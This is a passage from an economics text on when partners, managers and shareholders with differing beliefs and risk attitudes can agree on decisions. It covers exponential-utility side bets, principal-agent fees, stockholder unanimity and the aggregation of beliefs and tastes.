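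The manager can also act on new information without losing the partners' agreement, provided that everyone interprets it in the same way. Suppose both partners accept the error rates of the engineer's test from the first section, so that a pass multiplies everyone's odds by 4.5. Anna's probability rises to 0.95, Ben's to 0.75 and the manager's from 0.62 to 0.88, which is again the logarithmic pool of the partners' probabilities. The same bet still works, and the partners also agree on whether the test is worth its price. But if Ben alone learns something that raises his probability from 0.4 to 0.6, he will judge the partnership's ventures as if the probability were 0.79, while Anna and the manager will still judge them as if it were 0.62.

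### Why no other utility function works

The exponential contract gives unanimity, but perhaps some other utility function would too. Suppose that the members rank every act in the same order under an efficient sharing rule. An extra dollar for the group in state s is worth

fᵢ(s) uᵢ′(zᵢ) × ∂zᵢ/∂x

to member i. People with the same ranking would exchange a little money in one state for a little in another at the same rate. The value to Anna must therefore be the same multiple of the value to Ben in every state and at every payoff.

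Efficiency now simplifies these values. By Borch's condition fᵢ(s) uᵢ′(zᵢ) equals m(x, s)/λᵢ, and m is common to everyone, so it cancels from the comparison. What remains is that the members' marginal shares are always in the same ratio. They add up to one, so each is a constant wᵢ, and the contract has the form

zᵢ(x, s) = wᵢ x + bᵢ(s).

The converse also holds, since constant marginal shares make the members' values proportional. An efficient contract therefore produces unanimity exactly when each member's fraction of an extra dollar is the same in all states and at all payoffs. The logarithmic contract does not meet this condition because, with equal weights, Anna gets two thirds of an extra dollar in success and a quarter in failure.

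A member's marginal share equals her fraction of the group's risk tolerance, so constant marginal shares keep the members' risk tolerances in fixed proportion. As with Wilson's linear contracts, this requires everyone's risk tolerance to have the same slope, b.

When two neighbouring states have the same payoff but the partners' beliefs diverge, the side bet moves a little money from Ben to Anna. Her risk tolerance changes by b times that amount, and his changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The tolerances have to move together, so the slope b must be zero. This holds for any payoff, so the slope is zero at every level of wealth that the members' shares can reach. Risk tolerance is therefore constant, which makes utility exponential. The same result holds for a larger group, because wherever its members disagree, some gain from the bets and others lose.

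If the members share the same beliefs, they don't bet with each other and this last comparison doesn't arise. The common slope can then be positive, so members with equal cautiousness and the same probabilities can delegate to any one of them. Members with unequal cautiousness or more unusual utility functions may also agree under a particular bargain. For example, twins with the same beliefs and the same risk-averse utility function agree on everything if they split each payoff equally. They usually stop agreeing if one of them negotiates a larger welfare weight. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that the shares stay linear over a range of welfare weights only if all members have linear risk tolerance with the same slope.

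The argument that exponential utility is necessary assumes that every pattern of payoffs across states is a possible act, and that the bets vary gradually from state to state. With only two states, partners can agree on every act even if neither has exponential utility. Suppose Anna's probability of success is 2/3, Ben's is 1/3, and their welfare weights are equal. They have the same utility function, with risk aversion that rises and falls with wealth in a regular cycle. The cycle's length is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, and risk aversion averages 1 over it. The efficient contract then splits the payoff equally and adds a bet of 0.347 on the outcome. The partners' holdings always differ by one cycle, so their risk tolerances are always equal and they agree on every act.

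This exception has little practical importance, since hardly anyone's risk tolerance rises and falls in a repeating cycle as wealth grows. It disappears if risk tolerance never falls as wealth rises, if the agreement has to hold for a range of welfare weights, or if the states form a continuum on which the members' densities are smooth. In that last setting, which Aase uses, people with different beliefs who are unanimous under one bargain must all have exponential utility, and they are therefore unanimous under every bargain.

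### Accepting a gamble over two rejected acts

So far the partners have settled their welfare weights before looking at any acts. Sometimes they can't, because an opportunity comes up while they are still arguing about the division. They can then choose between two acts without further argument only if one act is better under every possible division.

Each efficient way of sharing an act's payoff gives a pair of expected utilities, one for each partner. These pairs form a curve, the act's Pareto frontier. If one act's frontier lies entirely outside another's, the partners should choose the first act and can settle how to share the payoff later. If the frontiers cross, which act is better depends on how they share the payoff.

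Frontiers can cross even when beliefs agree. Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two members, one with utility ln w and the other with utility −e^(−w), who face a gamble with equal chances of paying them a total of 1 or 3.72. Under equal welfare weights, the logarithmic member receives 1 or 2.72 and the exponential member receives 0 or 1. The gamble is then worth a certain 1.65 to the first and 0.38 to the second, or 2.03 in total. If the weights are 2 to 1 in favour of the logarithmic member, the total is 2.07, and if they are 1 to 2, it is 1.97. The logarithmic member's risk tolerance rises with her wealth, so the gamble is worth more when she gets a larger share. Whether the two should prefer the gamble to a certain 2.03 therefore depends on how they divide the money.

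If the frontiers of two acts cross, a group can accept a lottery over the acts even though it would refuse each one alone. The first act serves the partners better on one side of the crossing and the second does on the other, so the outer edge of the two curves has a dent where they cross. Tossing a coin between a point on one frontier and a point on the other gives expected utilities halfway along the straight line between them, and this line can bridge the dent. If the partners' present position lies inside the dent, the coin toss can make them both better off even though neither act alone can.

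Pratt and Zeckhauser compare this to a couple choosing between a tennis holiday in the Bahamas and a shopping trip to Paris. Each would rather stay at home than go on the other's holiday, however short, but both might agree to toss a coin to decide where to spend a week.

The logarithmic partners from the beginning of this section have equal cautiousness, so their frontiers can cross only because their beliefs differ. Suppose they can hold their 200 in cash or put it into the venture, which would turn it into 300 or 100, and everyone will learn the venture's outcome either way. A buyer offers Anna 135 for her stake and Ben 82.5 for his. If the partners stay together, a contract worth 135 to Anna is worth at most about 82 to Ben, even with the best side bets, whether they hold cash or choose the venture. They should therefore sell if they have to choose between cash and the venture in advance.

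Suppose a coin decides between cash and the venture, and Anna gets 73 per cent of the total in success and 31 per cent in failure. The contract is worth 123.5 to Anna and 94.3 to Ben if the coin picks cash, and 148.7 to her and 73.2 to him if it picks the venture. Before the toss it is worth 135.5 to her and 83.1 to him, and both turn the buyer down. But the toss has to bind them, because if the coin picks cash and the buyer's offer is still open, Anna will want to take it.

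Pratt and Zeckhauser call such a case a "Horror". Their Theorem 4 shows that when a group agrees on probabilities but its members do not all have linear risk tolerance with the same cautiousness, Horrors exist at every interior level of the members' wealth, except possibly under isolated bargains. Theorem 6 extends this to groups that disagree on probabilities, where only groups whose members all have exponential utility avoid Horrors.

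The proof of Theorem 6 first rules out unequal cautiousness, much as the proof of Theorem 4 does. It then takes a group with equal but positive cautiousness, such as the logarithmic partners, and alters one of its acts. Adding money in the states that Anna considers likelier than Ben does, and removing it elsewhere, helps her relative to him at the old welfare weights. One can choose the amounts so that the new frontier still passes through the old position. Reaching that position now requires different weights, so the new frontier has a different slope there and the two curves cross.

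With exponential utility this cannot happen. The product of belief and utility found above implies that member i's expected utility is −e^(−cᵢ/aᵢ)V, where V is the sum of q(s) e^(−x(s)/A) over the states and is the same for every member. If we drop the minus signs, raise each member's figure to the power aᵢ and multiply the results, the fixed payments cᵢ cancel, so the product is V^A everywhere on an act's frontier. The frontiers of two acts are therefore either identical or never meet, and the better act is the one with the smaller V.

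Wilson raised the problem in 1968. Rosing (1970), in *The Formation of Groups for Cooperative Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, gave sufficient conditions for ordering decisions by their frontiers and showed that the expected utility of a suitable surrogate gives the same order. He also found conditions under which two parties would provisionally delegate to such a group. According to Pratt and Zeckhauser, Rosing established that crossings exist when beliefs differ, and Donald Wallace proved the central result for both cases, by a long and difficult argument, in an unpublished 1974 Harvard thesis. Their own proof is simpler and also shows that Horrors occur almost everywhere.

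It is debatable how much crossing frontiers should worry a group. Amershi and Stoeckenius considered the ban on crossings far too strong a requirement, because a group that commits to one sharing rule in advance has a complete ranking of acts even when frontiers cross. Pratt and Zeckhauser also think Horrors may be less unreasonable than they look, since a fair compromise may well alternate between projects that suit different members. They leave open whether real groups often behave this way. Crossings matter most to a manager if the members are likely to renegotiate the division, since each new bargain may reverse her earlier choices.

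### Bets, public outcomes and constant tolerance

If nobody learns how a refused venture would have turned out, refusing it cancels the bet. Refusal is then worth 0 to each partner in the table, not 0.092. Suppose they are offered a venture that pays 1 if it succeeds and loses 1.1 if it fails. Accepting it with the bet is worth 0.058 to each of them. If the bet holds even after a refusal, both refuse, because the bet alone is worth more. If refusal cancels the bet, both accept. They still agree, but they accept a venture that leaves both worse off than the bet alone would, because accepting is their only way to bet.

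The bets must also cover every disputed question that affects the available acts. If Anna and Ben have bet on the success of a drilling project but not on the price of oil, they will still disagree about acts whose payoffs depend on the price. Exponential utility makes the missing bet easy to add. If each partner considers the two questions independent, the logarithms in the contract sum, so the partners can write a separate bet for each question. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that with other utility functions, the best bet on a disputed question generally depends on how other matters turn out, including those on which everyone agrees.

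The more strongly the partners disagree, the more they must stake. If Anna's probability of success were 0.99 and Ben's 0.01, each would have to put up 2.3 times their risk tolerance, or $230,000 in the example above. As one partner's probability for a state approaches zero, the stake in that state grows without limit. If a partner cannot pay, or a court would not compel them to, that partner will not hold the position the contract assigns, and the two will no longer agree about ventures.

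Most members have other income that the partnership knows nothing about, but with exponential utility this need not change the contract. If Anna's salary y is uncertain but independent of the state, her expected utility from a share z is −E[e^(−y/a)] e^(−z/a). The salary contributes only a constant factor, so the same contract works and she ranks the group's acts as before. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that members with logarithmic or power utility generally lose their linear risk tolerance when they face such background risk.

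Constant risk tolerance is the hardest condition to believe, because richer people can usually tolerate larger risks. Tolerance only needs to be constant over the range of wealth that could result, but the side bets widen that range. In the table, Anna's result from the accepted venture ranges from −0.5 to 1 without the bet and from −1.05 to 1.35 with it.

If tolerance varies with wealth, partners who agree about small ventures can still disagree about large ones. Suppose Anna and Ben have logarithmic utility and $100,000 each, which gives each the same initial tolerance as in the table. With equal welfare weights, their efficient bet leaves Anna with $133,300 in success and $50,000 in failure, and Ben with $66,700 and $150,000. Suppose they keep this bet but split every venture equally, as exponential partners would. For very small ventures, each acts as if the probability of success were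 0.6. Both accept a venture that pays $10,000 or costs $8,000, and they value it almost equally. If the amounts are ten times as large, Anna refuses because failure would leave her with only $10,000, but Ben accepts, although he, unlike Anna, thinks the venture will probably fail.

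## Getting agreement through a fee or through market prices

In much delegation, one owner hires one manager and pays her a fee. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, asked when a fee can make the manager want what the owner wants.

### A fee that makes two people choose alike

The manager picks an act, the act produces a payoff x, and she keeps the fee φ(x) while the owner keeps the rest. Let u_P be the utility of the owner (the principal) and u_A that of the manager (the agent). Ross's principle of similarity requires

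u_P(x − φ(x)) = k u_A(φ(x)) + c, with k positive.

If the two agree on the probabilities, the owner's expected utility from any act is k times the manager's plus a constant. The same act is then best for both, so the owner does not need to monitor her. Ross credits the condition to Wilson, who proposed it in his theory of syndicates and studied it again in a 1969 paper on incentives for decentralised decisions.

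Almost any two people can find a fee of this kind, but it may share risk badly. Suppose the owner is risk-neutral, the manager has logarithmic utility, and amounts are in thousands of dollars. One similar fee pays the manager 10 if the payoff is 100, 20 if it is 116.9 and 5 if it is 88.1. Both are then indifferent between a sure payoff of 100 and a coin toss between 116.9 and 88.1. The toss pays 102.5 on average, so the owner would keep 92.5 on average if he paid a flat fee of 10. Under the similar fee he keeps only 90 on average, because he is paying the manager to bear a risk he would not mind bearing himself. But a flat fee gives her no reason to prefer a good act to a bad one.

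Differentiating the similarity condition shows when a fee avoids this waste. The ratio

[u_P′ / u_A′] × [(1 − φ′) / φ′]

must be the same at every payoff. Efficiency, by Borch's condition, makes the first bracket constant, and a fee that is linear in the payoff makes the second constant. Any two of similarity, efficiency and linearity therefore imply the third, as Ross stated. For a similar fee to be efficient over a range of bargains, both people must have linear risk tolerance with the same slope.

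Outside this class, the owner usually has to give up some efficient risk sharing to motivate the manager. Ross found a family of decision problems in which the owner doesn't have to, whatever the two utility functions are. It includes many problems in which the manager must guess an unknown quantity. The difficulty also disappears when the manager is risk-neutral, because she can bear all the risk herself. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an owner gains nothing by monitoring such a manager.

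### When the owner and the manager disagree

Ross names different beliefs as an important reason to let the fee depend on the state, and then assumes common beliefs for the rest of his analysis. A fee that depends only on the payoff can't align people who disagree, for the reason given in the first section. With beliefs f_P and f_A, the condition becomes

f_P(s) u_P(x − φ(x, s)) = k f_A(s) u_A(φ(x, s)) + c(s).

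This version does not require exponential utility if the owner and manager accept an inefficient contract. Suppose both are risk-neutral, the owner gives success a probability of 0.5, and the manager gives it 0.8. The manager's fee is 38 per cent of the payoff in success and 71 per cent in failure. An extra dollar of payoff is worth $0.31 to each of them if it comes in success and $0.14 if it comes in failure, so both choose as if the probability of success were 0.68. The contract is inefficient by their own beliefs because the owner gets most of the payoff in success, which the manager thinks is more likely than the owner does.

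To have efficiency as well, they generally need exponential utility, as the previous section showed. Let the owner's risk tolerance be 3 and the manager's 1, in units of $100,000, with the same beliefs as before. The efficient fee is

φ = x/4 + (3/4) ln(f_A/f_P) + a fixed payment.

The manager receives a quarter of the payoff, with 0.35 added after a success or 0.69 subtracted after a failure. Both now choose as if the probability of success were 0.59.

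Suppose a venture pays 4 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. If the manager's fee were just a quarter of the payoff, she would value her part at 0.47 and the owner would value his at −0.02. If the fee includes the side bet and no fixed payment, the venture raises the value of her position from 0.04 to 0.15 and the value of his from 0.12 to 0.44, so both want it.

### Why the manager might misstate her belief

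The owner can't observe the manager's belief, 0.8. If the fee formula uses the belief she reports, she gains by misreporting it. Before any venture is on offer, her best report is 0.69. She then receives 0.24 on success and pays 0.35 on failure. By her true belief, the bet is worth 0.09 to her, compared with 0.04 if she reports honestly. Its value to the owner falls from 0.12 to 0.04.

The manager gains by understating her confidence because the formula sets the odds of the bet as well as its size. She pays 1.95 in failure for every 1 she receives in success if she reports honestly, but only 1.48 if she understates. She and the owner then no longer agree on which ventures to choose, because the smaller bet doesn't fully offset the true difference in their beliefs. She chooses ventures as if the probability were 0.69, while the owner judges them as if it were 0.55. The owner has a similar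 incentive to misreport his own belief.

Behaviour during negotiation is a poor guide to beliefs. Leonard and Zeckhauser's *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a mail-order company that offered a young artist a percentage of gross sales for her china designs. She asked for a fixed fee instead. She may have disliked the risk or doubted that the china would sell, and a contract that assumed the wrong reason would give her an unsuitable stake in the sales.

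Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, found pay rules that lead the managers of semi-autonomous divisions to report accurately and to decide as a team would. His managers have information that the head of the organisation needs. The owner here wants to know an opinion that he does not share and will not adopt, and he wants it only to set the terms of a bet. (Agents who must first be paid to gather information are a separate problem.)

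The manager would not need to report anything if she could buy the bet at odds she cannot influence. If an outside market offered odds corresponding to a 0.59 probability of success, she would choose to receive 0.43 in success and pay 0.61 in failure. This is the bet in the efficient fee plus a fixed 0.08. The owner would choose the other side. An owner who quoted the odds himself could shift them in his own favour, so the remedy depends on a market with many traders.

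### Shareholders who trade at the same prices

Shareholders can often agree without any special contract, because they have already traded securities. Suppose there are three possible states (a boom, steady trade and a slump) and two securities. A bond costs 1 and pays 1 in every state. A share in a company costs 0.7 and pays 2 in a boom, 1 in steady trade and nothing in a slump. Anna's probabilities for the three states are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The company is considering a small new plant, and each unit would pay 3 in a boom, 2 in steady trade and 1 in a slump.

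Anna expects a unit of the plant to pay 2.2, and Ben expects 1.8. One bond and one share together pay exactly the same as a unit and cost 1.7, so neither wants the company to spend more than that on a unit. Both want the company to build it if it costs 1.6 and oppose it if it costs 1.75, even though each expects it to pay more than 1.75.

Each investor buys shares until one more is worth exactly its price to them. If both have exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 1, Anna holds 0.88 shares and Ben holds 0.18. Anna holds more because she is more optimistic, and the added risk lowers the value of another share to 0.7 for her, the same as for Ben.

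Satterthwaite (1981), in *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems*, expresses this with implicit prices. An investor's implicit price for a state is what she would pay now for an extra dollar in that state, and it reflects both her probability and her marginal utility. Investors can have different implicit prices for the same state, but the total value of a traded security's payoffs at each investor's implicit prices must equal the security's market price. Investors therefore agree on the value of any project whose payoffs a portfolio of traded securities can reproduce, a condition economists call spanning. Ekern and Wilson (1974), in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets*, state that all shareholders judge a decision alike if it does not change the set of return distributions available to investors in the economy as a whole.

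Anna and Ben would agree under any smooth, risk-averse utility functions, provided that both can trade freely. The example used exponential utility only to determine the number of shares. The baseline result, that people who rank all acts alike must share a belief, does not apply because the company chooses only among payoffs that Anna and Ben can already buy and sell.

Shareholders whose marginal valuations are equal agree about small changes to the company's plan. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) shows that, for large changes, if the company already has the plan with the highest market value, no shareholder wants any other spanned plan once trading is over. Risk aversion extends the result to large changes because any plan that a shareholder prefers must be worth more at her own implicit prices.

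### When the company's decision moves prices

If the plant is large enough to change market prices, spanning no longer guarantees agreement. Suppose Anna and Ben each start with 0.53 shares, so she plans to buy 0.35 and he plans to sell 0.35. If the plant lowers the share price from 0.70 to 0.65, Anna saves about 0.017 and Ben loses the same amount. Ben may therefore oppose the plant even if it is worth more than it costs.

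Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *Stockholder Unanimity in Making Production and Financial Decisions*, compare two approaches to shareholder agreement in the papers of 1974. Ekern and Wilson assumed that shareholders do not want to trade after the decision, so price changes bring them no gains or losses. They concluded that shareholders would agree, but not necessarily on maximising the company's market value. Hayne Leland's paper of the same year also gave conditions for agreement without trade. Leland in 1973 and Radner (1974), in *A Note on Unanimity of Stockholders' Preferences among Alternative Production Plans*, studied the case with trade. Agreement in that case requires the assumption that the company's plans leave the prices of the spanned payoffs unchanged. All shareholders then want the highest market value.

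For the second assumption to hold, it is not enough that each investor takes prices as given. In Grossman and Stiglitz's example, every customer may treat the price of water as fixed, but the owner of the only well knows that doubling sales will lower it. Grossman and Stiglitz also doubt that shareholders will refrain from trading. In their model, people trade on news that arrives between the production decision and the output, and spanning alone no longer produces agreement.

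Zierhut and Hara similarly object that Radner's argument rests on a loose analogy with complete markets. A shareholder cares about how a price change affects both the value of her holdings and what she pays for her purchases. They find two ways to restore agreement before trading begins, provided that other securities already span the company's plans. One is for prices to stay fixed, as they can when a company has constant returns to scale, but only under further restrictions. The other is for everyone who trades to be an original shareholder, so that compensation can settle the conflict, just as Anna's 0.017 would cover Ben's loss.

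Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, argued that shareholders want their company to maximize its market value whenever each company is negligible in the economy, with or without spanning. They may still disagree about which plan achieves this, and Hart thought disagreement more likely without spanning, because shareholders then have to guess some of the prices they need. Zierhut and Hara add that his result relies on several assumptions about the market equilibrium, including that each production plan leads to only one equilibrium.

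### When prices do not depend on who is rich

Agreement at current market prices doesn't determine whose beliefs those prices reflect. Economists say that a securities market aggregates if its prices don't depend on how wealth is divided among investors, so a single composite investor can represent them all. Mark Rubinstein studied this in 1974, as did Michael Brennan and Alan Kraus in 1978. Amershi and Stoeckenius showed that these aggregation results are equivalent to those on unanimity in syndicates.

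If a dollar moves from Ben to Anna, prices stay the same as long as she spends it on the same securities he would have bought. With exponential utility, both would put an extra dollar into the bond whatever they believe, because the dollar does not change their risk tolerance. With logarithmic utility and a separate claim on each state, people divide their spending in proportion to their probabilities. If Anna gives success a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4, she spends 80 cents of the dollar on the success claim when he would have spent 40, so the transfer raises the price of that claim.

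This is the same condition that determined whether the partners in the previous section were unanimous, so the same utility functions satisfy it. Shareholders can still agree on spanned projects in a market that does not aggregate. For example, if Anna grows richer in the logarithmic case, the market price moves towards her belief, and she and Ben both use the new price to judge the company's plans.

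### When no security matches the disagreement

A market is incomplete if its securities cannot reproduce every pattern of payoffs. For example, the bond and the share cannot reproduce a project that pays 1 in steady trade and nothing otherwise, so their prices are consistent with any value for the project between 0 and 0.7.

Whether this causes trouble depends on what Anna and Ben disagree about. With the beliefs above, each would pay 0.38 for the project. Anna's probability is twice Ben's in a boom, equal to his in steady trade and half of his in a slump. The logarithm of that ratio falls in equal steps from boom to slump, and so does the share's payoff. Exponential investors can therefore make the side bet they want with the securities they have, by holding more or fewer shares.

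Now suppose Anna and Ben agree on the share's average payoff but not on how much it varies. Anna gives the states probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both still value a share at 0.7, but she would pay 0.53 for the steady-trade project and he would pay 0.19. If the project costs 0.4, market prices do not show which of them the company should follow.

Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that a firm should average its shareholders' valuations, weighted by the shares they hold after trading. If Anna and Ben are the only shareholders, with 0.77 and 0.39 shares, the average is 0.42 and the project passes. Anna could then compensate Ben and still gain. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed in 1979 that the weights should be the shareholders' original holdings. If Anna and Ben originally held equal shares, the average is 0.36 and the project fails. This rule also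 assumes that each shareholder expects the market to value the project as she does, and here Anna and Ben cannot both be right. Zierhut and Hara cite an example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which departing from this rule, with suitable side payments, benefits all the original shareholders.

A new security can remove the conflict. An entrepreneur could buy the steady-trade claim from Ben at 0.25, sell it to Anna at 0.45, and keep the difference without risk. Satterthwaite argues that, without transaction costs, people will keep creating such securities until the securities span every state that investors will be able to observe. He therefore expects shareholders to agree on routine projects, such as adding capacity for a product that already sells.

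He does not expect agreement on the first investment in a radically different technology. Equally qualified engineers may disagree sharply about whether it will work, and if no company plans to try it, nobody will find out. No one can then settle a security that pays depending on whether the technology works, so the shareholders have no market price to guide them and no way to bet before they decide.

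## Whether agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs should count

Most public decisions resemble the investment in an untried technology. When a country builds nuclear power stations or goes to war, every citizen lives with the same decision, and those who expect it to fail cannot sign a contract that pays them if it does. A group in this position may want to choose as one person would, with a single utility function and a single belief. It presumably also wants to respect unanimity, meaning that if every member thinks one act is at least as good as another, the group does too.

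Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995 within Savage's theory, that a group whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes can almost never respect all their unanimous preferences and also maximize expected utility. As Brandl (2020) states Mongin's result in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, a group that does both must have the same preferences as one of its members, unless all the members hold the same belief.

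John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that when everyone agrees on the probabilities, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The group's utility function must therefore be such a sum. Ben is indifferent among acts that change only Anna's pension, so the group has to rank them as Anna does. If her utility has any weight in the sum, the group can do this only by using her probability of 0.8. Likewise, if Ben's utility has any weight, the group has to use his probability of 0.4 for acts that change only his pension. It cannot use both probabilities, so either Anna's utility or Ben's must have no weight.

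If Anna and Ben had identical tastes, no such acts would exist, and the group could use any average of their beliefs. The surrogates of the earlier sections avoid the problem differently. They rank only the group's total payoff, after a contract has settled who gets what in each state, so they do not have to compare acts by their effect on Anna's pension. The weighted sum of expected utilities that an efficient contract maximises respects unanimity over all acts, including those that affect pensions, but no single belief and utility function reproduce this sum unless the utility varies with the state.

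### How two disagreements cancel

It is not obvious that a group should respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen, here called Carl and Dan, who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back down. Each has utility 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he dies. In one state Carl is the better shot and would win, and in the other Dan is and would win. Each man is 90 per cent sure that he is the better shot. His expected utility from the duel is therefore 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so both men want to fight.

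Suppose the group adds up the men's utilities with equal weights. Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, so the total is −4. The group should therefore call off the duel whatever probability it uses. Even with unequal weights, no belief would make it favour the duel as long as each man's utility has at least a sixth of the total weight.

Carl and Dan want opposite outcomes and expect opposite outcomes, so they favor the same choice. Mongin called this spurious unanimity in a 1997 working paper. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) gives a political example in which all citizens want their state to leave a union. Some want it to be open to the wider world and expect independence to open it, while others want it to be isolated and expect independence to isolate it, so at least one camp will get the opposite of what it wanted.

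Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society should not cite the men's agreement as a reason for the duel. They do not argue that anyone should stop it. They also worry that if no method can represent everybody, as the impossibility results imply, a ruling party may feel excused from trying to represent those who voted against it.

### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

They repair the unanimity condition by applying it only to acts whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts. If all members are indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too. This restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its belief is a linear combination of their beliefs.

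The utility half follows from Harsanyi's theorem, since the members agree on the probabilities of the acts in question. The belief half is more surprising. Suppose every member gives some event a probability of one half. They are then all indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it does not. The group must be indifferent as well, so it also gives the event one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this step to show that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and does so linearly. (The proof requires that one can divide the states as finely as one likes.)

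With equal weights, Anna and Ben would use a probability of 0.6. Logarithmic partners with equal welfare weights also arrived at 0.6, but unlike here, that result depended on their attitude to risk. The theorem does not fix the weights, so a member's belief may count for more or less than her tastes. Without further conditions, one member may get all the weight.

Brandl settles the weights by rescaling each member's utility to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, adding the rescaled utilities, and averaging the beliefs equally. If nothing better than victory or worse than death can happen to Carl and Dan, each man's utility for having no duel becomes 0.83. The two utilities then add up to 1 if they duel, whoever wins, and to 1.67 if they don't. Brandl derives the method from six conditions. One is that if the group is indifferent between two acts, and a newcomer's belief differs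 from the group's only in ways that do not matter to the choice, the newcomer's preference should break the tie.

A group that averages its members' beliefs can abandon its own plan when new information arrives. After a pass in the engineer's test, Anna's probability is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.75, which average 0.85. But a group that starts at 0.60 and updates as a single person would reaches 0.87. Suppose a venture is worth taking only if the probability is above 0.86. The group would plan to accept it after a pass, then refuse it when the pass came.

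Dietrich therefore requires the group to update by Bayes' rule. He also weakens the unanimity condition further, because an agreed probability can rest on conflicting beliefs. Everyone may think that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some may think so because they believe government advisers predicted harm and tell the truth, others because they believe the advisers denied it would cause harm and are mistaken. In Dietrich's version, unanimity binds the group only when its members agree on the probability of every event. If the group's preferences must also change continuously with the members', and there are at least three states, the group has to add utilities linearly and pool beliefs geometrically.

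This is the logarithmic pool that exponential partners use, although here nothing ties the weights to risk tolerance. In the earlier three-state example, both members gave the first state a probability of 0.4, but their pooled belief gave it 0.47. Suppose they are risk-neutral and have identical interests, and the group can take a gamble that gains 5 in that state and loses 4 otherwise. The gamble loses 0.4 on average by the members' agreed probability but gains about 0.25 by the pooled belief, so the group accepts it. Side bets justified the 0.47 in the syndicate, but a group whose members cannot bet with each other has no such justification. The pool keeps the group's belief consistent over time, but it may override the members on a question about which they agree. Dietrich suspects that no rule can avoid both inconsistency over time and this kind of overriding without letting one member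 dictate the group's belief.

### When members are unsure of their own probabilities

The trouble may come from asking each member for one exact probability. In Truman Bewley's model, a person considers a set of probability distributions plausible and ranks one act at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under all of them. If neither act does, she leaves the two unranked. Danan and colleagues found in 2016 that a group of such people can respect ordinary unanimity and still give weight to everybody's tastes, provided their sets have at least one distribution in common.

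Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that the conflict returns if abstentions count. They add a second principle: if no member considers X at least as good as Y, the group should not either. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which gives both utility 0. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the probability of Ann's good state is between 0.2 and 0.8.

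At a probability of 0.8, the reform is worth 10 to Ann, so she cannot say that the status quo is at least as good. Neither can Bob, because the reform is worth 10 to him at 0.2. By the second principle, the group may not say it either. Yet the average of their utilities from the reform is −20 in both states, so by that measure the status quo is better under every belief. Ann and Bob have the same set of beliefs, but their doubts come from opposite ends of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are sufficiently diverse, under this principle the group must either follow one member's tastes alone or count only the tastes of members who all hold the same single probability distribution.

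They avoid the problem by applying the principle only when the members have the same tastes over the outcomes at stake. For every way of picking one distribution from each member's set, the group's set must then include some average of the picks. The group therefore cannot discard a distribution that every member finds plausible.

How serious the new impossibility is depends on whether an abstention should bind the group. Neither Ann nor Bob has recommended the reform. If the group treats their abstentions as no opinion, it can respect both of their tastes, because they share every distribution, not just one.

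### Is a side bet an improvement?

Mongin's charge also applies to the contracts in the earlier sections, because both parties to a side bet expect to gain from it while holding contradictory beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In the first, Alice values an apple at two bananas, Bob values a banana at two apples, and they swap so each gets the fruit they prefer. In the second, Ann gives a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill gives it 1/3, and each bets a dollar on being right. The two trades are mathematically identical, but the fruit swap involves no mistake, while at least one of the probabilities in the oil bet must be wrong.

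"No-Betting-Pareto Dominance" proposes a stricter test than Pareto dominance. A change is a no-betting improvement if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs and there is also a single belief under which they would all prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose its initial $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, thinks the chance is 30% and provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal passes the test because they would still make it if both believed the chance was 90%.

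A pure bet never passes. If people start with fixed sums and only move money among themselves, their gains and losses add up to zero in every state. Their expected gains under any shared belief therefore also add up to zero, so at least one of them does not expect to gain. That person would not want the bet if they are risk-averse or risk-neutral.

We can apply the test to the exponential partners' venture and side bet, with money again in units of $100,000. Each partner, judging by their own beliefs, prefers every change in the table.

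| Change | Shared beliefs that would support it | No-betting improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| From refusal to refusal with the bet | None | No |
| From refusal to acceptance with half shares and the bet | Success above about 0.715 | Yes |
| From half shares to half shares with the bet, with Ben paying Anna 0.3 | None | No |
| From refusal to half shares without the bet, with Anna paying Ben 0.2 | Success above about 0.65 | Yes |

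The full contract passes when compared with doing nothing. Ben gains in both states, and Anna would gain at any probability above 0.715, including her own 0.8. But the bet fails on its own, and it also fails when added to a venture that the partners have already agreed to share. The result therefore depends on the starting point, and a bet can pass if it is combined with a good enough venture in a single contract.

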